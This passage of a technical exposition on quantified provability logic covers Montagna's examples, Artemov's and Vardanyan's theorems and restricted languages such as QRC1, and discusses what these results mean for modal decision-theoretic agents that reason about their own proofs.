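∃u ◇P(u) ∧ ∀v∃w □(P(v) → ◇P(w)).

It can't be true at any point of a suitable frame:

1. Suppose it is true at x0. The first half gives an object a0 and a point x1 above x0 where P(a0) is true.
2. The second half gives an object a1 such that P(a0) → ◇P(a1) is true at every point above x0, including x1. There is therefore a point x2 above x1 where P(a1) is true.
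3. Since x2 is also above x0, we can repeat step 2 with a1 in place of a0, and so on without end. The points x0, x1, x2, … then go up forever, which a suitable frame rules out.

The negation of the formula is therefore valid on every suitable frame. Montagna used a nonstandard model of PA to show that QGL doesn't prove this negation. Such a structure satisfies the axioms of PA but has extra, "infinite" elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. The points of Montagna's model are a root and the elements of this structure, with smaller elements above larger ones. One can go up forever by counting down from an infinite element. But induction holds in the structure, so no modal formula can single out such a sequence, and every theorem of QGL is still true in the model.

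At the root, the quantifiers range only over ordinary numbers, and P(n) is true at a point y if y × n is greater than a fixed infinite element b. If y × n is greater than b, so is (y − 1) × (n + 1). Therefore, whenever P(n) is true at y, P(n + 1) is true at the next point up, which makes Montagna's formula true at the root.

The endless sequence of theories that Christiano and Fallenstein constructed gives a second proof that QGL can't prove the negation of Montagna's formula. Let P(n) be the extra axiom of their theory Tn. If ZFC is consistent, all these theories are consistent, and each proves that the next is consistent. Montagna's formula is then true of PA, so its negation isn't a law, and QGL proves only laws. QGL should not include the negation even though it is valid on every suitable frame, because such validity doesn't make a formula a law.

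### A law that QGL misses

Montagna's other example is a law that QGL doesn't prove. Let T be a consistent theory with finitely many axioms, and suppose PA proves "if T is consistent, then PA+1 is consistent". One such theory is NGB, a version of set theory that has a finite list of axioms. Write [T] for the conjunction of T's axioms, with predicate letters for the relations that T describes. The law is

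◇[T] → ◇◇⊤.

The conclusion means that PA doesn't refute its own consistency, or in other words that PA+1 is consistent. PA proves the formula under every realization:

1. A realization turns [T] into an arithmetical sentence, and ◇[T] means that PA doesn't refute this sentence.
2. If T were inconsistent, we could take its proof of a contradiction and replace the predicate letters in every line with the chosen arithmetical formulas. The result would refute the arithmetical sentence. So T is consistent.
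3. By the choice of T, PA+1 is consistent.

QGL doesn't prove this law, because the law fails on a frame with only two points, one above the other. If both points have the same model of T, then [T] is true at the upper point, so ◇[T] is true at the lower one. But ◇◇⊤ is false at the lower point, since it requires two steps up.

The example is consistent with the theorem that every law is valid on suitable frames with finitely many points and finite domains. NGB has no finite models, so ◇[T] is false throughout any such frame.

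We could add the formula to QGL as a new axiom, and do the same for every other suitable T. Montagna asked whether a program could list all the laws, and if so, what their axioms would be. George Boolos had also asked the first question.

### Sorting sets by their quantifiers

A relation between numbers is decidable if a program can always work out whether it holds. The arithmetical hierarchy classifies more complicated sets by the quantifiers needed in front of a decidable relation to define them.

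| Class | n is in the set if and only if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | ∃k R(n, k) | programs that halt on input 0 |
| Π1 | ∀k R(n, k) | programs that never halt on input 0 |
| Σ2 | ∃j∀k R(n, j, k) | programs that halt on only finitely many inputs |
| Π2 | ∀j∃k R(n, j, k) | programs that halt on every input |

The Σ1 sets are the ones that a program can list. PA, like any system with a computable list of axioms and rules, has a Σ1 set of theorems.

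No program can list exactly the programs that halt on every input. If one could, we could write a program that takes a number k, runs the kth program on the list with input k, and adds 1 to the result. This program would halt on every input but differ from every program on the list.

QPL(PA) is at most Π2. A modal formula has finitely many predicate letters, so a realization of it is a finite list of arithmetical formulas, which we can code as a number. The formula is a law if for every j that codes a realization, there is a k that codes a PA proof of the resulting sentence. Checking whether k codes such a proof is mechanical.

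This gives only an upper limit on how complicated QPL(PA) is. The definition of a propositional law has the same form, yet Solovay's theorem implies that the propositional laws are decidable. To show that QPL(PA) reaches this limit, one has to express every question of the form "for every j, is there a k?" as a question about whether some modal formula is a law.

### Writing arithmetic with predicate letters

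Sergei Artemov took the decisive step in 1985 with a theorem about always true formulas, which are modal formulas that become true sentences under every realization, whether or not PA proves those sentences. For example, □p → p is always true but isn't a law. In the propositional case, Solovay showed that a decidable system called GLS proves exactly the always true formulas. Its axioms are the theorems of GL and all formulas □A → A, and its only rule lets us infer B from A and A → B.

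Artemov showed that with quantifiers, the always true formulas contain all the information about which arithmetical sentences are true. Smejda (2011), in the thesis *Provability Logic*, gives the proof in full. It begins by replacing the symbols of arithmetic with predicate letters, here written as Zero(x), Next(x, y), Sum(x, y, z), Product(x, y, z) and Same(x, y). The sentence 1 + 1 = 2 becomes

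∃x∃y∃z (Zero(x) ∧ Next(x, y) ∧ Next(y, z) ∧ Sum(y, y, z)).

Every arithmetical sentence φ has a translation of this kind, written φ°. But a realization can assign any formula to these letters. It could interpret Next(x, y) as "y is even", and then φ° would be unrelated to φ.

To exclude most such interpretations, let χ be a conjunction of finitely many theorems of PA, such as "every number has a successor", the rules for adding and multiplying, and the basic facts about equality. If a realization makes χ° true, its formulas describe a structure in which these theorems hold. One element of the structure acts as 0, another as 1, and so on, and PA can prove by induction that every number has such a counterpart.

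The structure may also have elements that aren't the counterpart of any number, as in a nonstandard model. Adding more axioms to χ can't prevent this. Arithmetical formulas can even define structures in which all the axioms of PA are true and so is "PA is inconsistent". Predicate logic alone can't exclude these structures, but formulas with boxes can.

### Boxes that force a relation to be decidable

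Let D be the conjunction, for each of the five letters, of two statements. For Sum they are

∀x∀y∀z (Sum(x, y, z) → □Sum(x, y, z))

∀x∀y∀z (¬Sum(x, y, z) → □¬Sum(x, y, z)).

If D is true, PA proves or refutes every statement about the sums of particular numbers in the structure. If PA is also consistent, a program can find the answers by going through all PA proofs until it finds a proof of Sum(x, y, z) or of ¬Sum(x, y, z). One of these proofs must exist because of D, and they can't both exist if PA is consistent. So if ◇⊤ ∧ D is true, all five relations are decidable.

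This excludes the unwanted structures because, by a theorem of Stanley Tennenbaum, the standard natural numbers are the only countable model of PA whose arithmetical operations are computable (Hermes and Kirst, 2023, *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory*). The proof needs only finitely many theorems of PA, so χ can include them all.

Suppose the structure has an element k that isn't the counterpart of any ordinary number. Then the counterparts of all ordinary numbers lie below k, by the basic facts about order in χ.

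1. PA proves that for any k, there are two numbers a and b that record, for each program with a code below k, whether it outputs 0 when run on its own code. This theorem is part of χ, so it also holds in the structure. There, a and b hold a record that covers every ordinary program.
2. A program can read this record. To look up an entry, it searches for an element that gives the right result when multiplied and added, and sums and products in the structure are decidable.
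3. Let Q be the program that, on input j, looks up program j in the record. It outputs 1 if the record has "outputs 0" for program j, and otherwise outputs 0. Q always halts.
4. Now run Q on its own code. Any calculation that halts also exists in the structure. If Q outputs 0, the record therefore has "outputs 0" for Q, so Q outputs 1. If Q outputs 1, the record doesn't have "outputs 0" for Q, so Q outputs 0. Both cases are contradictory.

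So there is no such k, and the structure is a copy of the natural numbers.

### Artemov's theorem

Let N be the modal formula ◇⊤ ∧ D ∧ χ°. PA can carry out the whole argument above, which gives Artemov's lemma: for every arithmetical sentence φ and every realization, PA proves the result of applying the realization to

N → (φ ↔ φ°),

where φ itself stays as it is. If N is true, in other words, the translated sentence has the same truth value as the original.

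Artemov's theorem follows quickly. An arithmetical sentence φ is true if and only if the modal formula N → φ° is always true:

- Suppose φ is true. Under any realization that makes N true, φ° is true by the lemma. Under any other realization, N → φ° is true because its "if" part is false.
- Suppose N → φ° is always true. Choose the natural realization, which interprets Sum(x, y, z) as x + y = z and the other letters in the same way. This makes N true, because PA is consistent, proves the theorems in χ and can check any particular sum or product. So φ° is true, and under this realization it is equivalent to φ.

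A program can write down N → φ° for any φ. So if some arithmetical formula defined the set of always true modal formulas, we could use it to define the set of true arithmetical sentences. Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula defines the set of true arithmetical sentences. The set of always true modal formulas is therefore outside the arithmetical hierarchy.

### From truth to provability

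We learn less about laws from the same translation. *On inclusions between quantified provability logics* (Kurahashi 2021) highlights an observation by Albert Visser and M. de Jonge that N → φ° is a law if and only if PA+1 proves φ. If PA+1 proves φ, then PA proves that PA's consistency implies φ. N includes the statement that PA is consistent, so φ° follows from N by Artemov's lemma. The proof of the other direction uses the natural realization again.

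No program can decide which sentences PA+1 proves, so no program can decide which formulas are laws. But a program can list the theorems of PA+1, so undecidability alone doesn't rule out a list of axioms for the laws.

Valery Vardanyan and Vann McGee independently proved that QPL(PA) is Π2-complete. This means that it is Π2 and that a program can turn any question about membership in a Π2 set into a question about whether some formula is a law. Their proof uses the fact that a law needs a PA proof for each realization, and that these proofs can all be different.

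Take any Π2 set X. We can describe it with a decidable relation R such that n is in X if and only if R(n, w) holds for infinitely many w. (If the original description is "for every j there is a k", let w code a list of the smallest suitable k for j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to some point. There are infinitely many such lists exactly when no j lacks a k.)

Now add a one-place letter G, and let Fn be the modal formula

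N ∧ E → ∃v∃w (v < w ∧ R(n, w) ∧ ∀z (□G(z) ↔ program v halts on z)).

Everything on the right except □G(z) stands for its translation into the predicate letters. E is the technical condition that □G has the same truth value for any two numbers that stand for the same element of the structure. Fn is a law if and only if n is in X.

Suppose first that n is in X, and take any realization.

1. A program can list the numbers z for which PA proves G(z), so there is a program v that halts on exactly these numbers. PA can prove this about v.
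2. Since R(n, w) holds for infinitely many w, it holds for some w greater than v. PA can check this by calculation.
3. PA therefore has specific numbers v and w with the required properties. Artemov's lemma and E carry these facts over to the structure that the realization describes, so PA proves Fn under this realization.

Now suppose that Fn is a law. For each number i, take the natural realization and let G(z) mean z = i.

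1. PA proves G(z) only when z is i. Since Fn is true under this realization, there is a program v that halts on i and on no other input, and there is a w greater than v for which R(n, w) holds.
2. Different choices of i need different programs, so there are infinitely many such v, and they include arbitrarily large numbers.
3. Each w is greater than its v, so R(n, w) holds for arbitrarily large w. Therefore n is in X.

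G acts as a dial that lets a realization demand a larger and larger w.

So every attempt to list all the laws misses at least one, which we can identify. Let X be the set of programs that halt on every input, and suppose some program lists only laws.

1. Pick out the formulas of the form Fn on its list. Each one gives a program n that halts on every input. Insert a simple program that always outputs 0 after each of them, and keep inserting it while waiting for the next, so that the list is endless.
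2. Let d be the program that, on input k, runs the kth program on this new list on input k and adds 1.
3. Then d halts on every input, so Fd is a law. But d differs from every program on the new list, so Fd isn't on the original one.

If we add Fd as an axiom, the same method produces another missing law. Even a program with a halting oracle couldn't list every law, because it can list only Σ2 sets, and the set of laws is Π2-complete and therefore not Σ2.

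### How complicated the always true formulas are

Artemov's theorem places the set of always true formulas outside the arithmetical hierarchy but doesn't determine how far outside. A program with an oracle for the truth of arithmetical sentences could test a modal formula under one realization after another and would eventually find one that makes the formula false, if one exists. The set is therefore at most Π1 relative to this oracle.

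Boolos and McGee (1987), in *The degree of the set of sentences of predicate provability logic*, proved that the set is no simpler. They found similar proofs independently, McGee first, and mention that Vardanyan seems to have found a different one. The proof has to turn the question of whether a program with access to the truth oracle halts into a question about realizations. No realization can use the oracle itself, because truth isn't definable in arithmetic. But a program that halts makes only finitely many queries, so an imitation of the oracle that answers those correctly is enough.

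The letter G stands in for a truth predicate. The modal formula requires that, as long as the program hasn't halted, G satisfies the rules of truth for all sentences with codes up to the current step. For example, G must hold of "for all x, φ(x)" exactly when it holds of all of φ(0), φ(1) and so on.

- If the program halts with the real oracle, we can let G be truth for sentences with fewer than some fixed number of logical symbols. Arithmetic can define this restricted kind of truth, and the formula requires nothing more of G once the program has halted.
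- If some realization makes the formula true, the program must halt when it consults G. Otherwise G would obey the rules of truth for all sentences, and arithmetic would define truth. Until the program halts, G gives the same answers as the real oracle, so the program also halts with the real oracle.

A later paper, *On the degrees of unsolvability of modal predicate logics of provability* (1994), derives both this result and Vardanyan's from one general theorem and notes that all the proofs start from Artemov's.

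### Smaller languages and simpler realizations

The proof uses several predicate letters, some with three places, but Vardanyan showed that the set of laws is Π2-complete even with a single one-place letter, as de Almeida Borges and Joosten mention. The result holds even for formulas in which no box occurs inside another box.

The box must be the source of the difficulty, because predicate logic without boxes is decidable if all the letters have one place. With a modal operator, one-place letters can express a relation between x and y, as in the formula ◇(P(x) ∧ Q(y)). Some other restrictions on the language do make the laws decidable or at least listable.

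Restricting the realizations to Σ1 formulas, which have the form "there is a k such that …" with a decidable condition, doesn't help either. Visser found a decidable system for the propositional laws under this restriction, but Alessandro Berarducci proved that with quantifiers, the set of laws is again Π2-complete.

The formulas Fn are enough to show this. If n is in X, PA proves Fn under every realization, including the Σ1 ones. If n isn't in X, Fn is false under one of the realizations that interpret G(z) as z = i. These realizations are all Σ1 because they interpret every letter as a simple decidable formula such as x + y = z.

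### Other theories

Replacing PA with another theory rarely makes the laws easier to list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Visser and de Jonge proved in 2006 that the laws are Π2-complete for a wide range of arithmetical theories. The key to their generalization was avoiding Tennenbaum's theorem. *Vardanyan's theorem for extensions of IΣ1* (de Jonge, 2005) covers every extension of IΣ1 that doesn't prove its own inconsistency. IΣ1 is a weaker version of PA that restricts induction to Σ1 formulas.

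The condition about inconsistency is necessary, as the theory PA + □⊥ shows. This theory adds to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. It is consistent by Gödel's second theorem, but it proves its own inconsistency, and so it proves every formula that begins with a box. We can therefore replace each boxed part of a modal formula with ⊤, which leaves an ordinary formula of predicate logic.

The laws of PA + □⊥ have a computable list of axioms. A formula of predicate logic is a law of PA + □⊥ exactly when the theory proves that the formula is a theorem of predicate logic, and a program can list these formulas. Predicate logic together with □⊥ yields nearly all the laws. One exception is ¬[NGB], the negation of the conjunction of NGB's axioms. PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, so is NGB, so PA + □⊥ proves that predicate logic refutes NGB's axioms. This makes ¬[NGB] a law of PA + □⊥,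 although it isn't a theorem of predicate logic.

This exception is of little use to an agent, because the box no longer distinguishes what the theory proves from what it doesn't.

### Different laws for different theories

The laws of quantified provability vary from one theory to another, whereas in the propositional case GL gives the laws for PA, for set theory and for any other extension of PA that has a computable list of axioms and proves no false Σ1 sentences.

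Montagna gave an example with ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Let T be a finite part of ZF that is strong enough to construct a model of PA+1. Then ◇[T] → ◇◇⊤ is a law of PA, as before. If the box is read as provability in ZF and the letters in [T] keep their usual meaning in set theory, the formula becomes "if ZF is consistent, then ZF plus the statement that ZF is consistent is also consistent", because T is part of ZF. ZF can't prove this, because if it did, ZF plus the statement that ZF is consistent would prove its own consistency.

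A stronger theory doesn't always have more laws. PA+1 proves everything that PA proves, but each theory has a law that the other lacks:

- N → (PA+1 is consistent)° is a law of PA+1, where the ◇⊤ in N means that PA+1 is consistent. It isn't a law of PA, because PA+1 would then prove its own consistency.
- χ° ∧ □⊥ → (PA is inconsistent)° is a law of PA, where □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. If it were a law of PA+1, then PA+1 would prove "if PA+1 is inconsistent, so is PA". But PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it would again prove its own consistency.

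Kurahashi proves that this is typical. If every law of one theory is a law of another, the second theory proves that the two are both consistent or both inconsistent. It also proves every Σ1 sentence that the first proves. Few pairs of theories meet these conditions.

### Different laws for the same theory

Artemov found that the laws can change even when the theory stays the same. The provability predicate contains a formula that describes which sentences are axioms, and two formulas can describe the same axioms without PA proving that they do. If a theory extends PA and proves no false Σ1 sentences, then for any Σ1 description of its axioms there is another Σ1 description of the same axioms under which some of the original laws no longer hold.

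For example, we could describe the axioms of PA as "the usual axioms and, if ZFC is inconsistent, also 0 = 1". If ZFC is consistent, this describes exactly the usual axioms. But under the new description, "PA is consistent" also implies that ZFC is consistent. The formula N → (ZFC is consistent)° is therefore a law under the new description but not under the usual one. By Kurahashi's theorem, some of the usual laws must also fail under the new description, because PA can't prove that the two consistency statements are equivalent.

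Every theorem of QGL is a law under every Σ1 description of the axioms. Kogure and Kurahashi show that this can fail for Σ2 descriptions. They consider finite frames with finite domains where no sequence of points goes up forever, but "above" need not be transitive. If a formula fails in a model on such a frame, there is a Σ2 description of the axioms under which PA doesn't prove some realization of the formula. Even □A → □□A fails on some of these frames, so it isn't a law under every Σ2 description.

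Kurahashi shows that, for Σ1 realizations, the laws of one theory are all laws of another if and only if the second theory proves everything the first does and also proves that the two provability predicates agree on every formula, including formulas with variables.

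## What the missing laws cost an agent that can already do arithmetic

A law is a formula that PA proves under every realization, so an agent that searches PA for facts about its own payoffs has access to every instance of every law, including the laws that a list of axioms leaves out. For example, QGL doesn't prove Montagna's law ◇[NGB] → ◇◇⊤, but PA proves every sentence we get by replacing the letters in [NGB] with arithmetical formulas. This is a strong reason to doubt that Vardanyan's theorem prevents an agent from reasoning in general terms about its own proofs.

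Vardanyan and McGee's theorem is about formulas, not agents. Except where a source is named, the conclusions about agents below are inferences from that theorem and the definitions.

What every list misses is a uniform statement, which we can write in the language of PA. Number the realizations, and let A_r be the sentence that realization r produces from the modal formula A. "A is a law" then becomes

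∀r □A_r.

If A is a law, PA proves □A_r for each particular r, by the first derivability condition. But for some laws A, PA can't prove ∀r □A_r. If it could prove this for every law, a program could list all the laws by searching through PA's proofs. The list would contain only laws, because PA proves only truths. Vardanyan's theorem rules out such a program.

For at least one law, then, PA proves each realization separately, but no single PA proof covers them all. The Barcan formula fails here too, with realizations in place of the proof codes in Montagna's example. A stronger theory such as ZFC may prove that more formulas are laws, but if it proves only truths about arithmetic, it still can't prove this of every law.

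How much this matters depends on whether the goal is to choose an action, predict a particular agent, or show that a design works in every environment.

### Choosing an action

An agent and its universe are particular programs, so "the payoff is u" is a particular arithmetical formula, and the agent deals with one realization. Slepnev's agent, for instance, reasons only about the outputs of two specific programs.

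Suppose we let this agent use any instance of any law as an extra axiom. PA already proves all these instances, so the agent would find the same payoff claims and take the same action. The agent needs only instances to choose an action, so the lack of a complete list of laws does not harm it.

Agents do miss good payoffs, but because they lack an axiom rather than a law. In the earlier universe that pays 10 for an action if PA is consistent, the agent needs the consistency of PA as an axiom. Adding every law wouldn't supply that axiom, because PA already proves every instance of a law.

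Under the informal test in cousin_it's post, a problem is fair if every available action implies some outcome and the agent can prove these implications. Here too, the agent has to prove them for the problem it faces, not for every problem with the same logical form.

An agent that reasoned only in QGL would be worse off, because it would treat "the payoff is u" as an uninterpreted letter and could miss consequences that PA proves. With a finite list of actions and payoffs, an agent can often replace arithmetic with GL without loss, because GL proves a formula without letters exactly when PA proves its translation. QGL can't replace arithmetic in this way, but an agent that can already search PA doesn't need a replacement.

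### Predicting a particular agent

Predicting a known agent in a known universe also concerns a single realization, but it can still be impossible, even when the agent's description contains no quantifiers.

Take a program q that has nothing to do with the agent. Cooperating pays 1 if q halts and 0 if it doesn't, while defecting pays one half. The agent cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, the payoff is 1", and otherwise defects. Let c stand for "the agent cooperates" and h for "q halts". If the agent cooperates, the payoff is 1 exactly when q halts, so

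c ↔ □(c → h).

This has the same form as the equation B ↔ □(B → q) solved earlier, and the solution is □h. So the agent cooperates exactly when PA proves that q halts, which is exactly when q does halt. It gets 1 in one case and one half in the other, which is the best any agent could do. Nisan's agent would make the same choices.

No program can predict this agent for every q, because such a program would solve the halting problem. There are only two actions and three payoffs, and GL solves the equation completely. The difficulty is finding out whether □h is true.

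We can also choose a q that defeats any particular predictor. Let T be a consistent theory that extends PA and has a computable list of axioms, and let q search for a contradiction in T. The search never ends, so the agent defects. But T can't prove this:

1. If q halts, PA can check that it does. So PA proves h → □h.
2. If T proved that the agent defects, it would prove ¬□h, and therefore ¬h.
3. ¬h means that T is consistent, and T can't prove its own consistency.

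PA+100 earlier failed to predict escalating modal UDT in a universe that used the predictor. Here the universe only runs q. Barasz and colleagues mention an even simpler way to defeat prediction by defining an agent's action with a sentence that no PA+n can settle, such as one stating that the theory combining all of PA+1, PA+2 and so on is consistent.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out that a search can fail to find a proof of φ without there being a proof of ¬φ, and without the theory proving that the search fails. This matters for predictions of this kind. Their programs search only for proofs up to a fixed length, so the theory can always prove that a failed search fails, although this proof may exceed the limit. Our agent searches without a limit and defects if there is no proof of h. To predict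 that it defects, a predictor has to prove that there is no such proof. PA can never do so, because it can't prove that anything is unprovable, but PA+1 can when q is an obvious infinite loop.

Adding a complete list of the laws as axioms would give the predictor nothing new, for the same reason as before, but the list would contain other information. Kurahashi likewise remarks that the laws contain much information about the theory. The formulas Fn from the proof of Vardanyan's theorem can express any Π2 question, including whether q runs forever. A predictor could wait for the corresponding formula to appear on the list and conclude that q never halts. It would then be using the list as an oracle for arithmetic, and an oracle for the halting problem would answer the question more directly.

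Some predictions about infinitely many agents need only a single proof. *Fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a formula φ(n) for which PA proves

∀n (φ(n) ↔ □φ(n + 1)).

If we read φ(n) as "agent n cooperates", then each agent cooperates exactly when PA proves that the next one does. The post applies Löb's theorem to all the agents at once, since working through them one at a time fails when each depends on the next. If PA proves ∀n φ(n), then by the converse Barcan formula it proves φ(n + 1) for each n, and the equivalence gives φ(n) for each n. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □∀n φ(n) → ∀n φ(n), and by Löb's theorem it proves that every agent cooperates. The only quantified law this argument uses is the converse Barcan formula, which QGL already has.

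### Proving that a design works in every environment

A designer may want to know how well an agent will do before knowing where it will run. Vardanyan's theorem does present an obstacle to answering this question, as a small change to the halting example shows.

An environment is now a realization, meaning any choice of arithmetical formulas for some predicate letters. For a fixed modal sentence A in these letters, the agent gets 1 for cooperating if A is true in the environment and 0 if it is false, and it still gets one half for defecting. The agent follows the same rule as before, so by the same calculation it cooperates in environment r exactly when PA proves A_r. When it cooperates, A_r is true, so it gets 1.

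The agent therefore gets 1 in every environment if and only if A is a law, because a law must hold under every reading of the predicates and each environment supplies one such reading. Vardanyan's theorem implies that no program can list exactly the payoff rules under which this agent always gets 1. Like the theorem, this holds even for rules with a single one-place predicate letter and no box inside another box.

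| Question about the agent | Can a program list every "yes" case? | Can a program list every "no" case? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it get 1 in a given environment? | yes | no |
| Does it get 1 in every environment, if A is propositional? | yes | yes |
| Does it get 1 in every environment, if A has quantifiers? | no | no |

The last two rows show the effect of adding quantifiers. A propositional rule also faces infinitely many environments, but GL can be used to decide whether the rule is correct. With quantifiers, no procedure can confirm every correct design, even given unlimited time. Ordinary predicate logic is undecidable too, but a procedure can still list all its valid formulas, which is impossible for quantified provability logic.

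Designers can still prove many general guarantees. If A is ∃u □P(u) → □∃u P(u), QGL shows that the agent always gets 1. If A is Montagna's law about NGB, QGL isn't enough, but PA can formalize the argument that this formula is a law. Similarly, whether a program halts on every input is a Π2-complete question. Programmers often prove this for particular programs, although no method works for every program that has the property.

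Finite models help to find bad designs. Kogure and Kurahashi describe how Artemov and Japaridze turn a finite model in which a formula fails into a realization that PA doesn't prove. For a designer, this realization is an environment in which the agent doesn't get 1. The Barcan formula, for example, fails in a model with two points:

- The lower point has one object, which has property P at the upper point.
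- The upper point also has a second object, which lacks P.

Every object that exists at the lower point has P at all points above it, but at some point above, something lacks P. So if the payoff rule is the Barcan formula, the agent defects in some environment and gets only one half.

This test doesn't catch every bad design, because the negation of Montagna's formula about endless sequences is valid on every suitable frame but isn't a law.

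An agent that has to approve a successor for unknown environments faces the same problem as its designer. This problem is separate from the Löbian obstacle, which arises even in a known environment. A complete list of laws wouldn't remove that obstacle, because it comes from Löb's theorem, which GL already contains.

### What the decision procedure for GL made possible

This may understate the loss. Much of what researchers know about modal agents concerns whole classes of them, and much of this knowledge depends on tools that fail when formulas have quantifiers. In *From halting oracles to modal logic*, Fallenstein observes that both steps of the analysis, finding the fixed point and working out whether it is true, are decidable. With quantifiers, some equations have no explicit fixed point in QGL, and evaluating a solution may require answering arbitrary questions of arithmetic.

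The strongest optimality results depend on these tools. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that modal UDT does at least as well as any other modal decision theory on any provably extensional problem, if it searches for proofs in a theory that can prove what the other decision theory does and what payoff it gets. According to a comment on the post, no special axioms are necessary, because a strong enough consistency axiom settles any given modal formula without letters.

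This has no quantified counterpart. A formula's quantifiers have no effect unless it contains predicate letters, and a realization can then put any arithmetical sentence in the formula, including sentences that no PA+n can settle. As a result, there is no longer a general way to calculate which agent designs do better.

Other results about modal agents don't need a decision procedure. Barasz and colleagues consider agents that look only at what the opponent does against them, and not at how it treats a third player. They prove that if PA proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot:

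1. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, it can also prove that this proof exists, and so that FairBot cooperates in return.
2. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates too, so the agent's formula receives a provably true sentence in both cases.
3. PA can replace one provably true sentence with another, even inside a box. The agent therefore cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

The argument also works if the agent's formula contains quantifiers, because the sentences that PA exchanges have no free variables. The theorem as stated covers only modal agents.

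A modal agent acts the same way against any two opponents that PA proves behave alike. For example, JustBot cooperates with a player exactly when PA proves that the player cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code can exploit JustBot, but no modal agent can, because JustBot and FairBot provably act alike against every opponent. This theorem rules out infinitely many possible exploiters, so there is no need to check them one by one.

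Abram Demski describes a practical consequence of the loss in a comment on cousin_it's post. If an agent considers all programs as possible universes and looks for lower bounds on expected payoffs, there are no longer finitely many outcomes, and the modal methods can't replace a halting oracle. Like the earlier agent with real-valued payoffs, this one has to stop searching after a limited time. It can still make decisions, but an observer has no general procedure for predicting them.

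Without such a procedure, researchers can still look for a general argument. Duclaux and colleagues found one for a match between two programs whose outcome was an open problem. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof, up to a given length, that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof, up to the same length, that its opponent defects. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, and the proof system treats the two words symmetrically. Swapping them throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, so one program's search succeeds exactly when the other's does, and the programs play opposite actions. DupocBot can't cooperate, because it would need a proof that CupodBot cooperates, which would be false. It therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the length limit. The researchers checked this result in Lean,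 along with a general theorem that swapping the two actions in any pair of programs also swaps them in the outcome.

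## Restricted languages whose laws can be listed

Vardanyan's theorem applies to the full language, in which quantifiers, connectives and boxes can combine in any order. For some smaller languages, a program can list the laws or even decide which formulas are laws. How much this helps a designer of agents depends on which statements about payoffs those languages can express.

The proof of Vardanyan's theorem relies on formulas such as

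∀x∀y∀z (Sum(x, y, z) → □Sum(x, y, z)),

which force the letter Sum to stand for a decidable relation. This formula needs three variables, an implication, and a quantifier that reaches into a box from outside. The first three restrictions below each give up one of these.

### Formulas with one variable

A one-variable formula uses only the variable x, though it can have several quantifiers. Examples are ∃x □P(x), □∃x P(x), the Barcan formula and its converse.

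Artemov and Dzhaparidze (1990) showed that QGL proves every law of this kind. (Dzhaparidze is an older spelling of Japaridze.) Their main theorem is that a formula isn't a law if it fails in a finite model, meaning a model on a suitable frame with finitely many points and finite domains. Every one-variable formula that QGL doesn't prove fails in such a model. A program can therefore test any one-variable formula by searching for a QGL proof and a finite countermodel at the same time, since one of the searches always succeeds.

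For example, the program would reject □∃x P(x) → ∃x □P(x) when it reached a model with three points and two objects, a and b. Two of the points, s and t, lie above the third. P is true only of a at s, and only of b at t. The formula is false at the third point because each point above it has an object with P, but neither object has P at both.

Having one variable is a much stronger restriction than having one letter, since Vardanyan's theorem holds even with a single one-place letter. In ordinary predicate logic, we can rewrite any sentence whose only letter is a one-place P so that it uses one variable. For example, ∀x∀y (P(x) ∨ ¬P(y)) is equivalent to ∀x P(x) ∨ ∀x ¬P(x). De Almeida Borges and Joosten point out that this no longer works for

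∀x∀y □(P(x) ∨ ¬P(y)).

This formula means that, for each pair of numbers, PA proves that if P holds of one, it holds of the other. We can't separate the quantifiers because both variables occur in the same proved sentence.

Mennen's rule fits the one-variable language. Let c be "the agent cooperates", L(a) "the payoff is at least a" and M(a) "the payoff is at most a". The agent cooperates if

∃a □((c → L(a)) ∧ (¬c → M(a))).

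However, the fact that a payoff of at least 7 is also at least 5 follows from a general statement about L that needs two variables. The one-variable laws cover only what follows from the form of the rule. Nisan's comparison of two payoffs doesn't fit at all, because the condition a > b contains two variables.

The commitment with one circumstance also fits, and a program can check its solution by testing the formula

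∃v □P(v) ↔ ∃v □(∃v □P(v) → P(v)),

in which the inner quantifier reuses v. But a decidable language can still lack fixed points. Smoryński's equation B ↔ ∀u □(B → P(u)) has only one variable, and no formula solves it. A program can test any one-variable candidate for B, and it will reject every one.

### Formulas without negation

De Almeida Borges and Joosten allow any number of variables, and predicate letters with any number of places, but remove most of the connectives. Their formulas, called strictly positive, contain only ⊤, predicate letters, ∧, ◇ and ∀. The letters can apply to variables and to constants, which name unspecified objects. Without negation, we can't define □ as ¬◇¬.

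An implication can connect two complete formulas but can't occur inside one. We write φ ⊢ ψ for "ψ follows from φ". The system QRC1, short for Quantified Reflection Calculus with one modality, has these rules:

- Both ⊤ and φ follow from φ, and each half of a conjunction follows from the whole.
- If ψ and χ both follow from φ, then ψ ∧ χ follows from φ.
- If ψ follows from φ, and χ follows from ψ, then χ follows from φ.
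- If ψ follows from φ, then ◇ψ follows from ◇φ.
- ◇φ follows from ◇◇φ.
- If ψ follows from φ, and x is not free in φ, then ∀x ψ follows from φ.
- If ψ follows from φ(t), where t is a variable or a constant, then ψ follows from ∀x φ(x).
- If ψ(x) follows from φ(x), then ψ(t) follows from φ(t). Conversely, if ψ(c) follows from φ(c) for a constant c that occurs nowhere else in them, then ψ(x) follows from φ(x).

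For example, P(x) follows from ∀x P(x), so ◇P(x) follows from ◇∀x P(x). Since x isn't free in ◇∀x P(x), we get

◇∀x P(x) ⊢ ∀x ◇P(x).

The converse fails in the three-point model above. Each object has P at some upper point, but there is no point where both do.

QRC1's rules don't include the Löb axiom, but it proves every strictly positive implication that QGL proves. QGL would still prove the same strictly positive implications if we replaced its Löb axiom with the weaker □A → □□A, and even if we then added the Barcan formula. Strictly positive formulas are too simple for these principles to make a difference. This seriously limits QRC1's use for reasoning about agents, because many results about them depend on Löb's theorem.

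### Why QRC1 is complete

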